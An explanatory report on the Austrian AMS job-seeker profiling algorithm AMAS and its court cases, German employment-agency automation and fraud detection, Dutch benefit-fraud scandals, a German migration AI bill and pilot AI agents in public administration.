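Critics first objected to the inputs. AMAS used sex and age directly, and health impairment as a yes-or-no variable. The AMS answered that the deductions resulted from the choice of comparison group, and that young people would have received a bonus instead if the developers had started from older people. That is correct, but the gap between old and young would have been the same size. On care duties, the AMS wrote that its regressions had shown an effect on employment only for women.

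It also denied using ethnic origin, saying the model used only three citizenship groups. Allhutter and colleagues object that the model put people with a "migration background" in a separate population, and that the term was not publicly defined. This category very likely overlaps with ethnic origin.

Critics then argued that the weights reflect discrimination by employers. If firms avoid hiring women with children, mothers find work more slowly and the regression gives them a lower score. The AMS did not really dispute this. It said the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market, and an honest forecast had to include it. This answers the charge that the AMS invented a disadvantage, but it doesn't justify distributing public help according to the forecast, because an office could just as well use a low score as a reason to spend more on someone.

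The argument therefore depends on whether a low score leads to worse help. The AMS pointed out that unemployed women were over-represented in the middle group, which was to get the most intensive support in its offices, and under-represented in the other two. In long spells of unemployment, the model gave women a bonus. Ms Huber's deduction, for example, moves her from light support to more intensive advice. The −0.14 became a symbol of the dispute, but at the upper threshold it could get a woman more help. It does not show the effect at the lower threshold, because the low group depends on the long-term models, whose coefficients Holl and colleagues did not publish.

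The argument is stronger for other groups. The AMS wrote in its letter that older people and refugees were over-represented in the low group. It justified giving this group fewer expensive training programmes by saying that, in its experience, such programmes hardly improved their chances. They lose little if that is right, but if it is wrong, the AMS is withholding help from people whom employers already avoid.

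AMAS predicted who would find work, not who would benefit from a course, so it could not settle the question. A person with a 20 percent chance of finding work might reach 40 percent with training, while someone at 50 percent might gain nothing. Finding out would require comparing similar people who did and did not take the course.

Finally, critics feared that the model would reinforce its own predictions. People in the low group would get less training, fewer of them would find work, and the next version of the model would learn from those results. Allhutter and colleagues note that advisers' corrections and special programmes could weaken this effect. The AMS promised to keep its programmes for women and older people, but after the minister changed the target, it no longer guaranteed women half of the support budget. AMAS never went into compulsory use, so the feared effect remained a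 prediction.

### The ban and the first ruling

On 16 August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned the AMS from using AMAS from 1 January 2021 unless it had a suitable legal basis by then. The later judgment, Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), sets out the authority's reasons. The authority considered the general statute on the AMS too vague to permit profiling, which produced new information about people. It also saw a breach of Article 22. Under internal guidelines, advisers made the final decision, but in the authority's view these guidelines did not bind the AMS and nobody could review compliance with them, so it could not rule out that some decisions would rest on the score alone.

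netzpolitik.org reported that the authority had stopped the "job centre algorithm" and was demanding a legal basis. In the introduction, which *Schlagwort* reproduces, the site described AMAS as a system that was to judge job seekers' chances of training. The AMS would have disputed the verb, since on its account the advisers did the judging.

The Federal Administrative Court agreed with the AMS on 18 December 2020 and lifted the ban. It held that the statute allowed the AMS to use the data and that every assessment involves weighting, whether by a person or a program. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention. The authority had warned that advisers with little time would routinely adopt the score. The court treated this as a question of misuse, outside the scope of the case. netzpolitik.org reported that AMAS could be in use nationwide from the spring,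 according to the introduction in *Schlagwort*.

That did not happen. In May 2022 the AMS was still planning the nationwide introduction, according to *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Chamber of Labour and the trade union federation.

### When is an adviser's review real?

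The data protection authority had meanwhile taken the case to Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, which waited for the EU court's Schufa ruling. Two weeks after that ruling, on 21 December 2023, the Austrian court set aside the 2020 decision. It agreed with the AMS that there was a legal basis for processing the data, including health data, because the statute described the AMS's tasks and the permitted data clearly enough and did not have to mention profiling.

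The court applied the decisive-role test for Article 22, even though the AMS, unlike Schufa, would both calculate the score and use it. If the AMAS score largely determined a person's group, calculating it was an automated decision, even if an adviser formally assigned the group. Training and guidelines might show that advisers did not rely *solely* on AMAS, but the score could still be decisive.

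The lower court had not examined what else advisers considered or how much weight they gave the algorithm's result, so the case went back for a hearing. The outcome mattered a great deal to the AMS, because the judges found nothing in its statute that would authorise an automated decision of this kind.

The evidence was mixed on how freely advisers could decide. They interviewed every client and knew about things that AMAS had no data on, such as motivation, debts, addiction and housing. AMS instructed them in a guide to focus the conversation on the client's opportunities rather than on the group or the percentages. In its training slides, AMS (2020) called AMAS a "second opinion" and said that advisers made the decisions, but it listed exceptions. Advisers did not make the final decision when an AMS rule fixed the client's group, as it could for young people, or when a "perspectives check"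 produced a different result from theirs. With young people, though, they were following a fixed rule rather than a score.

Allhutter and colleagues doubted that advisers would have time to disagree with the algorithm. Advisers were supposed to explain the score, discuss it and give reasons for overruling it, while the AMS hoped the system would make advice more efficient. Advisers also could not tell which predictions were wrong. In Poland, where employment offices used a similar system, a study found that staff hardly ever changed the suggested category. This is the best empirical evidence for scepticism, but it comes from a country with different rules.

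On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS, this time after examining the advisers' role. PPC Land reports that the court found their involvement substantive, not merely formal. Advisers could see which factors had led to a classification and ask a colleague to check it, and they had to depart from it where their own assessment differed. The program could not overwrite their corrections. The AMS monitored corrections so managers could step in if an adviser accepted every suggestion. Each office also had an ombudsman for complaints.

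By the standard of the Dutch Uber case, these are good rules. Advisers heard the job seeker, had the relevant information and could change the outcome. The ruling is less convincing as evidence of what advisers did in practice. The court saw no signs that they would treat the score as decisive despite their instructions, but instructions show only what the AMS wanted. The most useful figures would be how often advisers changed a job seeker's group and how often they were right to do so. PPC Land mentions the monitoring but gives neither figure. A low rate of changes would be ambiguous, since advisers might agree with a good forecast or be in a hurry.

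The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the data protection authority could still try an extraordinary one, according to *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) by Eurofound, an EU agency. Eurofound also writes that the decision supports the continued use of AMAS, but VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the project was definitively over and that the AMS had been required to delete all the data connected with the system. The ruling may still help another authority with a similar plan.

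netzpolitik.org may not have covered this outcome. Its AMS topic page in *Schlagwort* lists no report on the judgments of 2023 or 2025. That is not conclusive, because the page also omits the site's report of December 2020. Still, someone following the case through that page would find the ban and never learn that a court had lifted it.

### The careers chatbot

The page does list a later AMS project, the Berufsinfomat, a chatbot launched in January 2024 that combines ChatGPT with the AMS's own information on careers, training and pay. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, said that it relieved advisers and answered in any language, according to The Local's *Austria launches new chatbot to help job seekers* (2024). The language support is an advantage for immigrants. OECD's *Berufsinfomat* (2025) explains that without the chatbot, users would have to search three databases that exist only in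 German.

netzpolitik.org filed its report under "discrimination" and wrote in the headline that the AMS was reaping ridicule. It called the chatbot a textbook example of the weaknesses an authority accepts when it uses such systems. A photo caption accused Kopf of being happy to innovate at the expense of groups that face discrimination. The AMS kept the chatbot. Thomas Mader, who runs its careers information, defended it in an interview as a powerful answer to the demands that AI makes on careers advice; the interview's title begins *Mit unserem KI-Tool AMS-Berufsinfomat haben wir im AMS also eine schlagkräftige Antwort*.

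The Berufsinfomat doesn't assign people to groups or refuse anyone a course, so Article 22 hardly applies to it. A biased answer could still put a user off an occupation, and no adviser checks the answers before users see them. The AMS warns users on its careers website that they are not dealing with a real person and that machines can make mistakes.

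## Automation and fraud detection in German job centres

Germany's Federal Employment Agency, the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, did not follow the AMS. In October 2018, the month the AMS announced AMAS, the German government told parliament that the agency gave its placement staff no software that recommended or ruled out particular forms of help, and had no plans to do so. The government said this in *Einsatz von Algorithmen und automatisierten Prozessen in Jobcentern* (Bundesregierung, 2018), its answer to a question by the Left party members Tatti, Ferschl and colleagues (2018), and added that no program then in use relied on AI or machine learning.

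The government's answers cover only the roughly 300 job centres that the agency runs jointly with municipalities. Municipalities run another 104 on their own, and the government says it does not know what software they use.

### From application to payment

People have been able to apply for basic income support entirely online since 2022, according to *Onlinedienste der Bundesagentur für Arbeit und Eingangszonen in Jobcentern* (Bundesregierung, 2026). After a security incident, the Federal Employment Agency began in April 2025 to require a second proof of identity at login, such as a fingerprint or a one-time password. The government knows that people struggle with this step, some because they have no smartphone or only an outdated device, but it has no figures on how many abandon an application. The login doesn't decide anyone's claim, but applicants who give up there and don't apply on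 paper have no refusal they could contest.

Her documents go into the electronic file. The joint job centres introduced it between August 2016 and June 2018, according to *Jobcenter* by Müller-Gemmeke, Lehmann and colleagues. About 60,000 people in these job centres had access to it in 2018, according to a government answer published by the Bundestag. The file only helps prepare decisions, by keeping everything about a case in one place.

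A caseworker then works out the benefit in ALLEGRO, the agency's program for processing claims. The agency's programs also help prepare the decision by warning staff when an entry looks implausible. To explore further automation, the agency worked with the consulting firm KPMG to build a prototype that simulated the automatic preparation of decisions on unemployment benefit. The prototype covered only cases in which the law leaves officials no discretion, and the agency did not put it into operation as part of the project.

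Ms Demir's adviser uses a different program, VerBIS, to help her find more work. It stores her skills and searches for matching vacancies, so it has some influence on which jobs she hears about. In 2018, the adviser chose courses and other support after assessing her needs step by step. The agency calls that assessment "profiling", although its advisers carried it out themselves.

### The AI tools of 2026

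The agency had about twenty AI applications in use by January 2026, according to its own list, *Die derzeit wichtigsten KI-Anwendungen in der Bundesagentur für Arbeit* (2026). Many help staff write texts or program code. The following relate most directly to individual clients' cases.

| Tool | What it does | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Document recognition for child benefit | Recognises certificates of training or study that parents submit | Prepares |
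| Document recognition for the start-up allowance (Einstiegsgeld) | Recognises employment contracts, extracts their contents and gives clients feedback | Prepares |
| Transfer of job advertisements | Suggests entries for the placement software, which staff confirm or correct | Prepares |
| Quality control of training courses | Uses machine learning to check the courses on offer | May steer which courses people find |
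| Knowledge assistant | Supplies staff with information before an interview | Prepares |
| Website chatbot | Picks the most suitable of several prewritten answers | Informs only |

None of the listed tools scores clients, and by the agency's description, none makes decisions. The child benefit tool comes closest to making them. The agency calls it "partial automation or decision support" for approving the benefit, which leaves open how much staff still check. If the program fails to recognise a certificate, a parent might lose a few minutes or several weeks, depending on how the case is then handled.

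The main reason for the automation is a shortage of staff. In *Digitalisierung von Arbeit und Arbeitsförderung* (Bundesregierung, 2024), the government wrote that the agency needs automation to at least partly make up for retiring employees. In 2023, 58 percent of applications for unemployment benefit were submitted online. A think tank at the labour ministry makes a similar case in *Selbstverpflichtende Leitlinien für die Modernisierung der Verwaltung mit Künstlicher Intelligenz*, pointing to the millions of applications for pensions and benefits each year. The government also acknowledged that people might find digital services a barrier, and said they could still visit in person or phone.

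When members of parliament asked whether the agency assesses the workplace effects of new technology beforehand, the government mentioned only a review of costs and benefits. This doesn't show that the agency neglects other risks, since the question didn't cover them. The agency's presentation *Die BI & KI Strategie 2030* (2023) describes a data ethics body and a risk assessment for every potential use of AI.

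The government is vaguer about what a human check has to involve. In *Kriterien und Grenzen für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz bei Verwaltungsentscheidungen des Bundes* (Bundesregierung, 2026), it insists that people keep final responsibility. When asked how it prevents them from simply approving a program's suggestions, it referred to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight. But the EU has postponed that article's duties for high-risk systems, among others, to December 2027. When asked which areas it considers unsuitable for decisions by AI, the government named none and referred to existing law.

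### How the agency looks for fraud

Once Ms Demir receives money, the job centre compares her data with employment records every month and with a wider range of income and asset records every quarter, according to the government's 2018 answer. The quarterly check includes other benefits and tax exemptions for investment income. If she has an undeclared second job, the system automatically notifies her job centre, where staff check whether she received too much.

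This steers the caseworker's attention, but unlike the risk score in Ms Demir's earlier housing claim, the comparison checks her own records for a contradiction rather than relying on what other people had done. A match can still be wrong. Most of the bodies involved identify people by their pension insurance number, but the tax office uses details such as name and date of birth, so a mix-up is conceivable.

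The agency also had a unit for "enterprise fraud management". Every month it searched for people receiving the same benefit twice. When there was a concrete suspicion, for example of a forged employment certificate or a sham job, it ran targeted queries on the agency's data and passed discrepancies to the job centres. It used decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions; anomaly detection, which looks for unusual cases; and "adaptive programs" modelled on past patterns of fraud.

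That description is hard to reconcile with the government's statement, in the same document, that no machine learning was in use. Although people can write a decision tree by hand and a program can flag anomalies by a fixed rule, programs that adapt to past fraud sound a lot like machine learning, and the government did not explain the difference. If past investigations concentrated on certain groups, such adaptive programs could repeat that pattern.

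### The centre against organised benefit abuse

On 1 July 2026, when most of a reform of basic income support took effect, the agency opened a centre in Nuremberg to combat benefit abuse. Vorkul (2026) investigated the centre for netzpolitik.org in *Das Schattenboxen mit dem „organisierten Leistungsmissbrauch“* ("Shadow-boxing with 'organised benefit abuse'"). It is to have 72 staff, and five regional centres are to follow in the first half of 2027. The six centres will cost more than 10 million euros a year in total. According to a parliamentary committee report, they are expected to save about three times that amount, an estimate based on two pilot projects in North Rhine-Westphalia and Berlin.

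The agency is concerned about a scheme in which criminals bring people from other EU countries to Germany, the newcomers pretend to have a job or a business so that they can claim top-up benefits, and the organisers keep the money. Vanessa Ahuja, the board member responsible, says such schemes are not a mass phenomenon but go beyond isolated cases. If she is right, a central unit makes sense, because it could compare cases across cities and find fifty odd employment contracts from the same employer where a single job centre might see only one. Some of the claimants would also be victims of the organisers.

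The figures give this case limited support. In 2025 the joint job centres opened 430 proceedings for suspected organised abuse and filed a criminal complaint in about three quarters of them. The agency knows the outcome of 39 complaints for that year, 10 of which ended in a fine. For 2024 it knows of 36 outcomes, including 3 fines, and for 2023 it knows of 44, including 6 fines. Vorkul points out that the law punishes organised fraud with imprisonment, so the courts apparently did not accept that these cases were organised fraud.

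About 5.2 million people receive basic income support, so there is one proceeding for every 12,000 recipients. The known problem is therefore small, but this ratio is not a fraud rate, because a proceeding may involve more than one person, the municipal job centres supply no data, and some fraud goes undetected. Comparing the 10 fines with the 430 proceedings would also be misleading, since prosecutors do not always tell the job centres how a case ended.

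The expected savings are difficult to judge for the same reason. Saving 30 million euros from 430 proceedings would require about 70,000 euros from each, which is a lot for one household but plausible for a ring with dozens of claimants. The centre might also find many more cases. Whether the estimate holds nationwide depends on how typical the two pilot regions are, and officials are unlikely to start a regional anti-fraud pilot where they expect little fraud.

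Ahuja also says explicitly that organised abuse is not limited to particular groups. The statistics on organised abuse cannot confirm this because they cover only non-German EU citizens. Job centres open proceedings for organised abuse only against this group, and they do not record other cases with organised perpetrators separately.

Experts quoted by netzpolitik.org doubt that the problem exists and fear that the centre will target people who already face racism. The Berlin initiative BASTA!, which supports benefit recipients in court, says that many people never get money they are entitled to, and that eastern Europeans in particular receive less than the law provides. BASTA! mainly meets people who have had trouble with a job centre, so its experience does not show how common such errors are. But it does point to a harm that the savings estimate may leave out, because if stricter checks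 deter people with valid claims, their unpaid benefits could look like savings.

None of this establishes that an algorithm selects the suspects. According to Vorkul, the centre is to take "preventive, analytical and coordinating" measures. "Analytical" could mean a risk score, or staff comparing employment contracts in a spreadsheet. The agency's list of January 2026 includes no tool for detecting fraud, but the list predates the centre and covers only the most important applications. The fraud unit's methods in 2018 show what the agency could do then, but the centre may not use them now.

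### Two Dutch warnings

netzpolitik.org has put the Austrian sorting of job seekers side by side with the automated search for benefit fraud in Dutch municipalities, in an article listed in *Schlagwort*. The Dutch system was called SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie. It combined data that different authorities held on people's work, taxes, benefits, debts and housing, and a risk model then picked out people whose data resembled a pattern associated with fraud. Their names went to the authorities as worth investigating. The authorities used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, so people came under suspicion partly because of where they lived, and nobody told them that the system had examined them.

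In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, and the government did not appeal. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the court nor the residents could check how the model worked or whether it discriminated. The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim. They left open whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

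In 2018, members of the German parliament asked whether the agency or the government planned to test something similar. The government said no and referred to its existing data comparison.

The childcare benefits affair did far more harm. Officials at the Dutch tax authority examined the applications that its nationality-based risk model had scored highest, without knowing why the scores were high. Under a very strict reading of the law, the authority could reclaim the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. The algorithm influenced who was investigated, but the repayment rule, which people had made and applied, was what made small mistakes ruinous.

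In December 2020 the Dutch government promised each recognised victim at least 30,000 euros, and in January 2021 it resigned over the affair. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for unlawful and discriminatory processing, which included using nationality to look for organised fraud. This is the closest parallel to the German centre, whose statistics on organised abuse also depend on nationality, though no one has shown that the centre uses similar software.

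The Netherlands opened a public register of government algorithms in December 2022, and in 2023 its data protection authority set up a department to coordinate algorithm supervision. A register would have helped people in the neighbourhoods where SyRI was used to learn that the system existed, but authorities were not at first legally required to list their systems. Germany's federal administration has an online catalogue of its AI systems, the "marketplace of AI possibilities". When members of parliament asked in 2026 which systems already assess risks or prepare decisions, the government referred them to that catalogue instead of listing any.

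### AI in migration offices

In late July 2026, the German cabinet agreed on a bill that would bring more automation to asylum seekers, visa applicants and people with a residence permit or a temporary suspension of deportation. These groups have even less room to object. Biselli (2026) explains the bill's three main changes for netzpolitik.org in *„Es geht um Entscheidungen über Menschenleben“* ("These are decisions about human lives").

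Authorities could use personal data from asylum and residence cases to train and test AI systems. They could also monitor their own procedures automatically, for instance to see whether they refuse applicants with similar characteristics unusually often. If the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees or a local immigration office doubted an applicant's statement, it could automatically compare the statement with information on the internet. The cabinet's version excludes biometric data from that comparison.

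The government wants faster, better and safer procedures. Natalie Pawlik, its commissioner for integration, supports the plan because AI could relieve bottlenecks and shorten the wait for a decision. A shorter wait would considerably help people who cannot work or bring over a spouse until an office replies.

Critics mainly object that the bill specifies too little. It requires authorities to prevent discriminatory algorithms from developing or being used, but lets them decide which precautions to take. Ferda Ataman, the anti-discrimination commissioner, wanted annual reports on the systems, according to information obtained by netzpolitik.org. AlgorithmWatch warns against exposing people to immature systems, and the refugee organisation Pro Asyl calls the bill a blank cheque for dozens of authorities. Pro Asyl wants the Bundestag to drop the bill or rewrite it completely.

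The federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, welcomes the aim of efficiency and wants authorities to use anonymous data where sufficient, then pseudonymous data, and identifiable data only as a last resort. She considers it too late for a person to check only the result of the internet comparison. She says an official should first establish concrete doubts, and an algorithm alone must never trigger the search. By the time a caseworker sees a warning, the search has already intruded on the applicant's private life.

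The bill's monitoring of procedures deserves more sympathy than the rest of it. An authority that checked its own refusals for patterns would have the figures on other people's cases that Ms Demir lacked. Those figures would help applicants only if the authority published them, so Ataman's demand for annual reports matters.

### AI agents for the civil service

Since March 2026, the digital ministry has funded municipal pilot projects in which generative AI takes over administrative tasks from caseworkers. *Digitalministerium will KI-Agenten für die Verwaltung* (Menhard, 2026) reports on these AI agents, programs that use a language model to work through a task in several steps. One agent, Spark, is supposed to check dozens of folders of expert reports for completeness and plausibility within a few hours. Thomas Jarzombek, a state secretary at the ministry, told a Bundestag committee that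 such agents would speed up procedures and improve decisions. They are meant to make up for slow digitalisation and a lack of staff.

Stefan Kaufmann of Wikimedia Deutschland, the association that supports the German Wikipedia, told netzpolitik.org that the ministry was treating symptoms. Authorities keep their knowledge in PDFs and text documents written for human readers. If they stored it as structured data, he argues, ordinary rule-based software could process many cases, give the same result every time and show which data led to it. In its introduction, the site calls agents opaque and too prone to error.

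Kaufmann's argument applies however many mistakes current models make. If Ms Demir's claim fails because her income is 12 euros over a limit, a rule-based program can show her the limit, her income and the subtraction. A language model may reach the same result, but its explanation is also generated text, and someone would have to check that it matches the calculation.

The ministry's best answer is that the documents already exist and that converting them would take years, while people kept waiting. AI and fixed rules can also work together. In the employment agency's tool for the start-up allowance, AI extracts details from an employment contract. A fixed rule could then calculate the entitlement, and a caseworker could check both against the original. Spark's task is harder to divide up, because judging whether an expert report is plausible takes more than finding a number in it. An official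 who has a few hours instead of several weeks for the same folders may have little choice but to trust the agent.
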